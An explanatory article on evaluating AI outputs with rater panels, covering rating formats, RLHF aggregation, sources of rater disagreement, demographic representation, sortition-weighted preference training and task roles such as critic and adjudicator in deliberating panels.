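# Evaluating AI outputs with deliberating groups of raters in different roles

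## What a rater panel is and what its ratings are used for

Companies that build chatbots and similar AI systems rely on people, and increasingly on other AI models, to tell good outputs from bad ones. A *rater*, often called an annotator in the research literature, is a person or model that judges an AI output. A *panel* is a group of raters whose judgments on the same outputs are considered together. On an ordinary panel, each member rates alone and a formula combines the ratings. On a deliberating panel, the members exchange reasons, usually between a first and a second rating, and some organisers also give them different roles. Deliberation takes more time, so it is justified only if it captures something that an ordinary panel's combined result leaves out.

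### How raters record a judgment

Raters mostly work in one of three formats: pairwise choices, scores or rubrics. For example, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the prompt "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One chatbot reply rejected physical discipline altogether, while another began to list acceptable ways.

In a *pairwise choice*, the rater sees two replies and picks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest version November 2026) describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Developers often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which reply won. The winning reply may still be incorrect, because the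 rater only judged it better than the other one.

A *score* is a number given to a single reply. Lambert's example scale runs from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), with 3 for a reply that is acceptable but nothing special.

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria against which a rater scores an output. In HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations for testing chatbots, each criterion carries positive or negative points and a grader marks it met or not met, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise clinical research, turns such marks into a score between 0 and 1:

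$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{points earned} - \text{penalties})}{\text{positive points available}}$$

An answer that earns 9 of 10 available points but contains one fabricated citation, which carries a penalty of 6, would score 0.3. The designers deliberately set the penalty high enough that one invented source outweighs getting both the direction and the size of an effect right (5 points together). With a rubric, whoever sets the points makes this judgment about what matters once, and every rater afterwards applies it.

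### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses ratings to change a model's behaviour. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, then works in four steps.

1. **Rate.** Raters compare replies to the same prompt, ideally replies from the model in training or a close relative of it.
2. **Aggregate.** Where several raters judged the same pair, the developer reduces their answers to one label, commonly by majority.
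3. **Fit a reward model.** A second model learns from the labelled pairs to give any reply a number, the reward, which should be higher for replies that raters would prefer.
4. **Train.** The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

The reward model stands in for the raters because training needs far more judgments than people can supply. Lambert estimates that even a smaller contract for human preference data costs around $500,000 and is typically delivered over six weeks.

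Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which links rewards to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two replies. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Suppose three of four raters prefer reply A. If the developer keeps all four votes, the best fit for that pair is 75%, a gap of about 1.1. If the developer keeps only the majority choice, the dissenting vote is lost and the pair becomes a single win for A. Nothing in that pair then limits the fitted gap, so the probability can approach 100%.

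Keeping every vote only partly fixes this. A gap of zero can mean that everyone found the replies equally good, or that half the panel strongly preferred each one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the pairs on which raters seriously disagreed. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5, their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they were trained on majority labels or on every vote. A model that predicted a spread of rewards as well as an average scored 0.62 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, which is better but still far from reliable. On one dataset, an LLM judge (a large language model that rates the outputs of AI systems) named a winner about as often when raters were divided (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

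### Ratings before release

In an evaluation, the developer holds the model fixed, collects its replies to a set of test prompts and asks raters whether the replies are good or safe enough to release. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) assembled an unusually large panel to study this kind of test, since most such projects use only three to five raters per conversation. After removing 19 people for careless work, they had ratings from 104 US raters, who had each judged the same 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe.

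The panel's majority differed from the in-house safety experts' label on 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the experts' label was unsafe and the majority's was safe. Three raters would have been too few to distinguish a 55% majority from a 90% one. A standard reward model reduces a panel's ratings to one answer, but an evaluator has no technical need to do so and can report the distribution.

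Human ratings are increasingly used to check automated ones. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the model GPT-4.1 to apply more than 41,000 criteria from HealthBench's physician-written rubrics to Google's AI-written answers to medical questions. HealthBench includes 60,896 grades from physicians for validating such a grader. Ratings can also inform written policy. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared rankings by about 1,000 people with rankings that a model derived from the company's rules for chatbot behaviour. OpenAI adopted some changes to the rules where the two differed.

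### What one label leaves out

The pet owner's question is a real prompt. Suppose a panel of four people scores the reply that rejects physical discipline.

| Rater | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Veterinarian | 5 | Thinks obedience is not worth frightening an animal |
| Handler of working dogs | 1 | Grants that corrections distress a dog, and accepts this for a dog that stays off the road |
| First pet owner | 1 | Takes "physically discipline" to include a light tug on the lead, and so finds the reply wrong |
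| Second pet owner | 5 | Agrees with the handler, but mixed up the two replies |

The mean is 3, or "acceptable, but nothing special", an opinion nobody on the panel holds. Four raters who each gave a 3 would have produced the same label.

The organiser then lets the second pet owner correct the slip, and the mean drops to 2. The organiser also rewrites the prompt to ask clearly about hitting, and the first pet owner's rating moves from 1 to 5, which brings the mean back to 3. The mean now reflects an even split between people who understood the question and read the reply properly but want different things from the chatbot.

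### Error, ambiguity and values

Each of the three causes in that example calls for a different response.

*Rater error* covers slips, haste, and answers with no opinion behind them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person had scored identical material at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and judged that in 25 of them the content offered no plausible basis for a preference. They had selected those cases for inconsistency, so the proportion can't be generalized to all ratings. However, *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a study in which raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four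 language tasks.

Majority voting is a reasonable defence against random mistakes by raters, but not all mistakes are random. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

An *ambiguous item* supports more than one reasonable reading. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). In one reply the chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it produced a command prompt and waited. Criteria can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who always applies the same reading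 will look perfectly reliable on a retest, so consistency checks miss the ambiguity. Extra votes only measure which reading is more popular, so the question needs to be rewritten.

Raters have a *difference in values* if they still disagree when they have the facts right and have read the item the same way. A *value question* is one on which informed people can differ because they weigh goods differently. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) offer a test in principle, which is to give raters the missing context, the relevant expertise and more time. This should reduce the disagreement that comes from error or missing information and leave the disagreement that comes from sincere differences of opinion.

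*Diverging Preferences* has the most detailed count of how much disagreement falls under each heading in ordinary chatbot data. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two collections of reply pairs, MultiPref (four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). By their definition of divergence, which excludes pairs with only ties or slight preferences, raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's public release had left out the examples with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it did so without them. The researchers then labeled samples of the diverging pairs with one or more of ten causes, grouped into four classes.

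| Class | Example of a cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Refusals | Two refusals that differ in manner | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the reply | 14% | 24% |

The classes fit the division into error, ambiguity and values only loosely. The errors in the last row are the chatbot's, and some raters missed or forgave them. The sorting also required judgment, and three of the researchers who labelled the same pairs agreed only moderately on the causes. Even so, the count shows that much of the disagreement in everyday chat data is about length and layout, and a developer has little need for a panel of stakeholders to learn about those preferences. Disagreements over refusals are closer to value questions, and their share depends heavily on which prompts the dataset contains.

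Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, warn against the opposite mistake of treating differences in values as errors. They reviewed 346 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They call the mistake the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which a developer treats each rater as a faulty instrument and discards ratings that differ from the majority's. When the outvoted raters belong to a social minority, majority rule can repeatedly remove the same people's judgments. In one study they cite, changing the demographic make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of verdicts on whether comments were toxic. Agreement can also be misleading, because raters who fear not being paid may give the answers they think the client wants.

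The argument is persuasive for toxicity and safety. It is less useful for interpreting a single dissenting vote, because the review sorts papers by theme and does not estimate how often raters dissent out of conviction and how often out of carelessness. The self-contradiction rate that Xu and Jurgens cite gives reason to expect that both are common. Xu and Jurgens also note that on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, demographic traits do not consistently explain who disagrees with whom. Aroyo and colleagues had 104 ratings per conversation and a record of how long each one took, but they still list separating sincere belief from noise as future work. In the pet example, the column of reasons distinguished the cases, and a deliberating panel is one way to collect those reasons.

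### Roles and deliberation

Panel members can have two kinds of role, which are easily confused. A *stakeholder role* is the standing or knowledge a rater brings to the panel, such as that of a clinician, patient or member of the public. A *task role* is the job a rater does within the panel, such as critic, facilitator or adjudicator. Either a patient or a clinician can serve as critic.

The dataset from Aroyo and colleagues has labels from two kinds of group, one whose members differed in background and one whose members differed in task. The researchers recruited the 104 raters for variety in age and ethnicity and gave them all the same task. The expert labels came from people with the same standing but different tasks. One safety expert proposed a label, and a pool of five verified it. Which stakeholders count as experts is open to dispute. Munir and colleagues complain that projects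 reward credentials and overlook lived experience, and they cite evidence that professionals overestimate how well people with intellectual disabilities understand simplified texts.

Whether a panel deliberates is separate from whether its members have different roles. On either kind of panel, each member first gives a *blind rating*, made before seeing anyone else's. That rating is final on an independent panel and a starting point on a deliberating one. The rubric review in *EvidenceAgentBench* involves limited deliberation among people with the same stakeholder role and the same task. If several physicians take part, each decides alone whether to keep, edit or delete a criterion, and the group then settles its differences in writing.

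### The order of the work

An organiser has to settle the panel's purpose first, because it determines who belongs on the panel. For example, a veterinarian's view should carry more weight on whether a training method injures dogs than on how blunt a chatbot should be with its users. After choosing the members, the organiser assigns their tasks and collects their blind ratings before the discussion, because nobody can recover these afterwards. The members then discuss and rate again, and the organiser compares the two sets of ratings, using agreement statistics and other tools, to see what the discussion changed.

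The *aggregation rule* comes last and turns many ratings into one result. The organiser does well to choose it at the start, because someone who has already seen the scores can pick the rule that gives the result they want. After the corrections, for example, the pet panel's scores were 5, 5, 1 and 1. The mean is 3, and there is no majority. If the organiser treats the two camps as groups and takes the lowest group mean, the result is 1.

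## Deciding what the ratings stand for and who should give them

The pet panel's corrected scores were 5, 5, 1 and 1. If the scores are judgements about whether physical discipline harms dogs, at least two people are wrong. If they are votes on how a chatbot should behave, nobody has to be wrong, and the organiser only needs a fair way to count them. The right raters, questions and formula therefore depend on what the scores stand for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for ratings: extension, evidence and authority.

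### Extension, evidence and authority

Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. A designer who thinks a rater got a case wrong has no reason to defer to the rater. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences".

When a rating serves as *evidence*, it gives the designers a reason to change their minds about a fact. The fact may be about the world, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people find a word offensive. People's ratings can be evidence of a community's views because the raters know the community well or because they belong to a representative sample of it.

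Under *authority*, the raters' decision gives the designers a reason to act on it, whether or not they think it is correct. A jury's verdict has some of this authority. A lone crowdworker lacks it, so Coyne requires that the raters be a random or representative group and that the company have agreed, at least implicitly, to let them decide.

The table applies Coyne's recommendations to the chatbot's reply about disciplining a pet.

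| Ratings stand for | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which reply fits our policy better? | Designers' own labels, agreement between raters | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Does this method injure dogs? | Agreement between raters | One verdict is usually enough |
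| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community | Would most dog owners find this reply acceptable? | Neither of the above | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot be able to give this reply? | Neither of the above | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Majority voting suits factual questions because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. Raters who have talked to each other are no longer independent, which is another reason to collect blind ratings first. The theorem doesn't apply to community views. If 70% of people find a word offensive, that percentage is the result to report, and a majority verdict of "offensive" would lose it.

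Low agreement between raters is a warning sign when they are all trying to establish the same fact, but in a sample of public opinion it may accurately reflect disagreement among the public. Organisers who don't use agreement as a check can still catch careless raters with attention checks and repeated questions, and can compare the sample with census figures.

### When the purposes get confused

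InstructGPT's researchers screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with 75% as a soft threshold. This is sensible for extension, but on a panel meant to represent the public it would be what Coyne calls *self-defeat*, where one part of the process undermines another. If 40% of the public disagreed with the designers about dog training, the screening would remove many of those people, and the remaining ratings would look like a consensus.

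Coyne finds a milder example in Anthropic's early work, where researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves but also discussed hard cases with them on Slack. Coyne grants that this may have been necessary in practice, but it mixed the researchers' opinions into evidence that was supposed to be independent. A company employee who sits in on a deliberating panel could have the same effect.

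A second failure, *fragmentation*, comes from vague instructions. A rater told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards, so different raters answer different questions. Coyne suggests that this partly explains the low agreement in many datasets. This is plausible, but Coyne reports no experiment that varies the instructions and measures the result.

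*Misattribution* means describing the raters misleadingly to the public. A company might present its raters as independent experts or as representatives of the public while choosing them for agreement and overruling them at will. If the model then causes harm, the raters appear to share the blame, although the company made the decisions.

Ratings can serve as both evidence and authority. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach the truth and because the state picked the jurors at random. But ratings can't have authority if they are meant as an extension of the designers' judgment, because choosing raters who agree with the designers removes the independence that authority requires.

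### Splitting the rating of a medical answer

Coyne's main advice is to divide the rating into dimensions instead of asking for one overall rating, and to treat each dimension according to what would make an answer to it correct. If an independent fact or a community's attitudes settle the answer, raters provide evidence about that fact or those attitudes. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing settles the answer, the organiser has to choose between extension and authority. A company's interest in how its own product speaks and the wish to keep someone clearly accountable both favour extension, while a large effect on the public favours authority.

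Suppose a user forgot last night's blood-pressure tablet and asks a chatbot whether to take two today. The chatbot tells them to skip the missed tablet and take the next one at the usual time.

*Accuracy* is a question for pharmacists and physicians, and a majority verdict is reasonable. Coyne uses medication dosage as an example of this kind.

The best raters for *clarity* are people who take such tablets, because whether patients understand an instruction is a fact about patients. The organiser can ask them what they would do next instead of asking for a score. Clarity differs in this respect from matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, which Coyne leaves largely to the company because they have no correct answer.

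*Whether the answer should be allowed* is a value question. Some people will put more weight on quick help for a patient who can't reach a pharmacist at night, and others on avoiding a rare but serious error by a system that can't see the patient's records. The considerations Coyne lists conflict here. The company will be held responsible, which favours its own judgment, but the public bears the risk, which favours a representative panel.

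Suppose 9 of 10 pharmacists call the answer accurate, 12 of 20 patients can correctly say what to do, and 55% of a representative panel would allow it. The clearest problem is the wording, which a developer can fix but could not have identified from a single "helpfulness" score.

Even when the ratings are split by dimension, the panel that decides on permission needs to know how often such answers are wrong, so the accuracy ratings should come first and inform its discussion. Somebody also has to decide how much each dimension counts. Coyne accepts this but replies that any single score already contains such weights, and that designers can again ask whether the weights should reflect their own judgment, evidence or somebody's authority.

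### Ways to fill the seats

The purpose narrows the choice of raters without settling it. Organisers have five common options, and many panels combine them.

| Raters | What they can contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Knowledge of facts that others miss | No special standing on value questions |
| Users | Whether an answer is clear and useful to them | May like an answer that is wrong or harmful |
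| Affected people | Harms that outsiders don't anticipate | Hard to identify and recruit |
| Demographic quotas | Protection against leaving whole groups out | Category may say little about a person's views |
| Random selection | A claim to represent everyone | Small groups may get no seat, and people can decline |

Users and affected people are often different. A carer may type the question about the tablet while somebody else swallows it.

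Coyne also separates *diversity*, which means covering a wide range of relevant differences, from *representation*, which means matching the population's proportions. A random panel of 20 has an 82% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. The organiser should reserve a seat for such a group if the panel is looking for ways an answer could hurt people. When the panel is estimating public opinion, the extra seat distorts the estimate unless the organiser reduces its weight.

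### What experts and lay people notice

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. Three chatbots answered each question, and the raters didn't know which chatbot had written each answer. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness and other clinical qualities, and the lay people scored whether the advice was actionable, easy to understand and trustworthy.

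| Mean score, from 1 to 5 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

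Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the physicians told the chatbots apart while the lay people rated them all about equally well. The lay ratings fit that conclusion on trust, where the highest and lowest chatbots were only 0.15 points apart, but not on actionability, where the gap was 0.71, larger than the physicians' gap on accuracy (0.54). More importantly, the two groups never rated the same criterion, so the study can't show that they disagreed or that expertise caused the different patterns.

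The study does offer a hint that the dimensions can conflict. Among ChatGPT's 30 answers, those that physicians rated more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand (a correlation of −0.37). The other two chatbots showed no such relationship. The finding is tentative because the researchers calculated 45 such correlations, of which eight passed the usual 5% threshold and about two would be expected to by chance.

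Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, gave experts and lay people versions of the same rubric, so the two groups' ratings can be compared directly. They took Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply in three ways: with no special instruction, as a close friend and as a therapist. The rubric covered nine behaviours in three families: soothing the writer, reframing the situation, and endorsing the writer's view of what happened and who was to blame. Endorsement matters because a warm reply can reinforce a mistaken or distressing interpretation.

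Two clinically trained experts marked which behaviours were present in 60 replies. In a separate study, 94 US adults rated 90 replies, including those 60, with about three people rating each reply. When both experts had marked an endorsing behaviour, a majority of the lay raters also marked it in 18 of 30 cases (60%). Lay majorities identified soothing more often (86%) and reframing somewhat more often (67%). They rarely marked endorsement when both experts agreed there was none.

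The difference didn't show up in overall approval either. Across about 9,000 replies scored by two LLM judges, the friend instruction increased endorsement and the therapist instruction reduced it. But lay raters scored the two styles almost equally for helpfulness, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who trained only on such ratings would have little signal against endorsement.

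The 60% detection rate is measured against a shaky expert standard. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two experts reached 0.80 on soothing but only 0.40 on endorsement. The rate is also imprecise, because with just 30 positive cases the true value could plausibly lie between 42% and 75%. The average lay rating of endorsement agreed with the average expert rating at 0.41. Averages are steadier than single ratings, so this doesn't show that lay people rate as well as experts, but it does mean that several lay raters together picked up something real.

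Detecting endorsement is also different from judging whether it is appropriate. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with someone who really has been treated unfairly can be the right response. A panel could have clinicians mark where endorsement occurs and then ask users and clinicians together whether it was appropriate.

### How ratings differ between demographic groups

Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters for their safety dataset by crossing three age bands with four ethnic groups and aiming for equal numbers in each of the 12 combinations. They treated demographics as a proxy for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Which group agreed most internally depended on the statistic. Latino raters ranked first on a standard reliability measure, but white raters ranked first on the share of people who chose their group's most popular answer.

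*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is larger and covers preferences between chatbots. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, filled in a survey, and most then talked to some of 21 language models about topics of their choice. The models' ranking depended on who was rating. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of this variation reflects different conversation topics, and even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings.

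Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group chooses for everyone. They repeatedly drew a small panel from their UK or US sample, adopted the model that the panel rated highest, and checked how well it suited other people. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that served the population badly. Panels drawn from a single group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. In the US sample, panels of 100 white participants chose models that suited the population slightly better on average than those chosen by representative panels of 100, but suited non-white participants less well. The most popular model in the US sample was chosen 45% of the time when shown alongside up to three others, so no panel could have picked a model that most people preferred.

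*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a later study of AI-generated images, recruited 637 raters in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. People from 20 to 30 of these groups rated each of the 1,000 prompt-image pairs that make up the DIVE dataset. The study reports differences between groups as the probability that a member of one group gives a higher harm score than a member of another, where 0.5 means no difference.

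| Comparison | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than white raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z higher than Gen X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences are statistically reliable but small. They are larger when raters give their own reactions than when they predict other people's, so a question that asks for predictions hides part of the variation that a diverse panel is meant to capture. The researchers chose images because they had divided earlier raters, so the results may not carry over to ordinary content.

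Rastogi and colleagues also divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders. A ratio of 1 means members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Black raters as a whole scored 1.12, while Black Gen Z raters scored 1.39 and Black millennials 1.30. Combining attributes can therefore reveal a shared viewpoint that a broad category obscures. But of the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity, only those two had ratios that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests.

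### Training on one group's feedback

Differences in ratings matter more if they persist after training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each judged five chatbot replies on gender-related topics. In a regression that controlled for other characteristics, men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did. These percentages come from a model of ordered categories and don't translate directly into points on the five-point scale.

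The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or white participants' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings, respectively. GPT-4o-mini assigned the final scores, so a higher score means that it rated the replies as more emotionally aware. These differences don't establish that one group's feedback is better.

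How the researchers handled disagreement affected toxicity more than which group gave the ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes, a gap more than twice as large as the one between women's and men's feedback. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping them all. A developer who recruits a diverse panel and then takes a majority vote may lose much of the benefit.

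### Choosing raters by lottery

Citizens' assemblies often use *sortition*, a lottery designed to produce a group that resembles the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies sortition to existing preference data in a method called DemPO.

1. **Set the quotas.** The researchers took US population shares for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. A panel had to match each share to within a tenth of its value, apart from categories such as "other".
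2. **Find the possible panels.** Their pool was the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable ratings. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.
3. **Design the lottery.** Many different panels meet the quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN assigns a probability to each so that the person with the lowest chance of selection has as high a chance as possible, then the person with the next lowest, and so on. People with the same recorded characteristics get the same chance.
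4. **Use the result.** A *hard panel* is one draw from the lottery, and the developer trains only on its members' ratings. A *soft panel* keeps everyone and weights each person by their chance of selection.

If $\pi_i$ is person $i$'s chance of selection, $L_i$ the model's average error on that person's preferences and $k$ the panel size, the soft panel minimises

$$L_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

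The average chance of selection here is about 10%. Someone from a scarce group with a 40% chance would count eight times as much as someone from an over-represented group with a 5% chance. A person's total weight does not depend on how many comparisons they made. The formula also gives the hard panel's average objective over all possible draws, because person $i$ appears in a fraction $\pi_i$ of them.

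To test the method, Sana and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on each version of the data. Their standard was a set of 75 principles for AI behaviour that an earlier project had drawn from about 1,000 US adults. They generated 3,000 questions from the principles, and an LLM judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models' answers. At the largest model size, 8 billion parameters, the model trained on the hard panel's data beat the one trained on everyone's unweighted ratings 61.8% of the time, while the soft panel's model beat it 52.0% of the time. The model trained on data from PRISM's own representative US sample of 230 people came second overall, and the hard panel's model beat it 57.6% of the time.

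The hard and soft panels have the same objective on average, so representativeness alone can't explain the large gap between them. The researchers drew only one hard panel, which may have been a lucky draw. They also gave every version the same number of training steps, so the model saw each of the hard panel's 5,737 comparisons about 20 times and each of the full pool's 57,750 only twice. The versions ranked in the same order when the researchers shortened the hard panel's training, but they didn't test whether a different draw would change the result. The soft panel's 52.0% is probably the better guide to what reweighting achieves, though it also includes the effect of giving every person equal weight regardless of how much they rated.

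The panel was also less American than one would expect from its quotas, which matched demographic shares but not nationality. Only 56 of the 145 members were in the US study group, and 27 were in the UK one.

In Coyne's terms, the experiment tests ratings as evidence about community views, since it measures whether ratings from a balanced panel bring a model closer to what Americans said they wanted. It doesn't establish authority, because the raters were people who had signed up for paid online studies and no company had agreed to follow their decisions.

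### The objection that identity is not a viewpoint

One objection to demographic quotas is that they treat a person's identity as a stand-in for their opinions. Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring an individual's views from a group average, which is an *ecological fallacy*. Considerable evidence supports the objection. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites work in which individuals often differed more than groups did.

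Demographics also do poorly on a stricter test, which is predicting how individual people will rate a text. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained a Llama 3 model to make these predictions. Adding demographic information to the text barely improved them for people absent from the training data. Members of the groups that Ali and colleagues compared were also far from agreeing with each other about toxicity. Agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

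The usual reply is that a quota can stop a panel from systematically missing people whose experiences differ, even if it doesn't predict what any one person will say. Small average differences can also affect results when a developer adds up thousands of ratings. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues supports this, since panels drawn from one group tended to choose models that suited others less well. If the panel is supposed to have authority, the case for quotas doesn't depend on prediction, because people can reasonably object to being excluded from a decision even if those included would have voted the same way. Sana and colleagues themselves describe quotas as "imperfect proxies for values".

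The reply works best for large samples and for claims to authority. It is weaker when an organiser wants knowledge of a particular harm, because the organiser can recruit people with the relevant experience, such as taking blood-pressure tablets, instead of people from a category that loosely correlates with it. An organiser who wants a range of opinions can ask about opinions during recruitment.

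The case for having raters represent demographic groups is weakest for a small panel with one seat per group. The largest difference in the image study was a 0.57 probability that a Black rater gives a higher harm score than a white rater, so one person from each group would reflect the direction of the average difference only 57% of the time. Assuming for simplicity that scores follow a bell curve, the averages of 25 people from each group would do so about 81% of the time. A discussion among 50 people is hard to run, so most deliberating panels will be too small to represent demographic groups statistically. Their members can contribute what they know and explain what they value, but the organiser shouldn't treat one person's rating as the view of everyone who shares their age or ethnicity.

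## Giving panel members different tasks

A panel member's special knowledge or unusual opinion helps the others only if it comes up in the discussion. Experiments on group decisions show that it often doesn't, so organisers sometimes give members different tasks to help bring it out. Each of the four main tasks guards against a different failure. Suppose a panel is deciding whether to allow the chatbot's answer about the missed blood-pressure tablet.

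- A *proposer* argues for a specific verdict, such as allowing the answer if it also tells users when to call a pharmacist. Without a proposer, the panel may never seriously consider that option.
- A *critic*, or *devil's advocate*, argues against the verdict that the panel is leaning towards, in case its members have agreed too quickly.
- A *holder of special knowledge* covers one subject for the whole panel. A pharmacist might point out that a few of these drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly, which the other members may not know.
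- An *adjudicator* decides what happens when members can't agree, so that the most persistent speaker doesn't win by default.

Some panels add a facilitator, who manages the conversation without arguing for a verdict. Most of the evidence on these tasks comes from psychology and management studies in which groups chose job candidates or solved mysteries rather than judging AI outputs.

### Facts that only one member knows

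In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose a student body president from three candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. When every member read all of these points, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, the researchers gave each member all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. These groups still had the full list between them, but only 18% chose A.

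Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. The group's combined information favours one option, but each member's own share favours another. Discussion didn't correct the problem. When the researchers tilted everyone's information towards B, the proportion of members who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

Stasser and Titus give two explanations. People tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. For illustration, suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. If $k$ members know a fact, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is

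$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^k$$

This gives a 30% chance that a fact is mentioned if one member knows it and a 76% chance if all four do. On a mixed panel, the pharmacist's warning is therefore less likely to come up than a fact everyone knows, even if nobody would dispute it.

It helps to tell the whole panel who knows what. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave groups of three a murder mystery and divided the important clues among the members. Groups were more likely to identify the murderer, and mentioned more of the divided clues, when the researchers told them which member had extra information about which suspect. Privately telling each member to expect extra information about one suspect had no such benefit. Researchers writing in Social Science Space (2013) found a similar effect in groups making a decision about a fictional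 company. Groups discussed the expert's information much more thoroughly when a majority knew who the expert was than when half or fewer did. If a panel includes a pharmacist, for example, the organiser should therefore tell everyone, not just the pharmacist, that the pharmacist is the person to ask about drugs.

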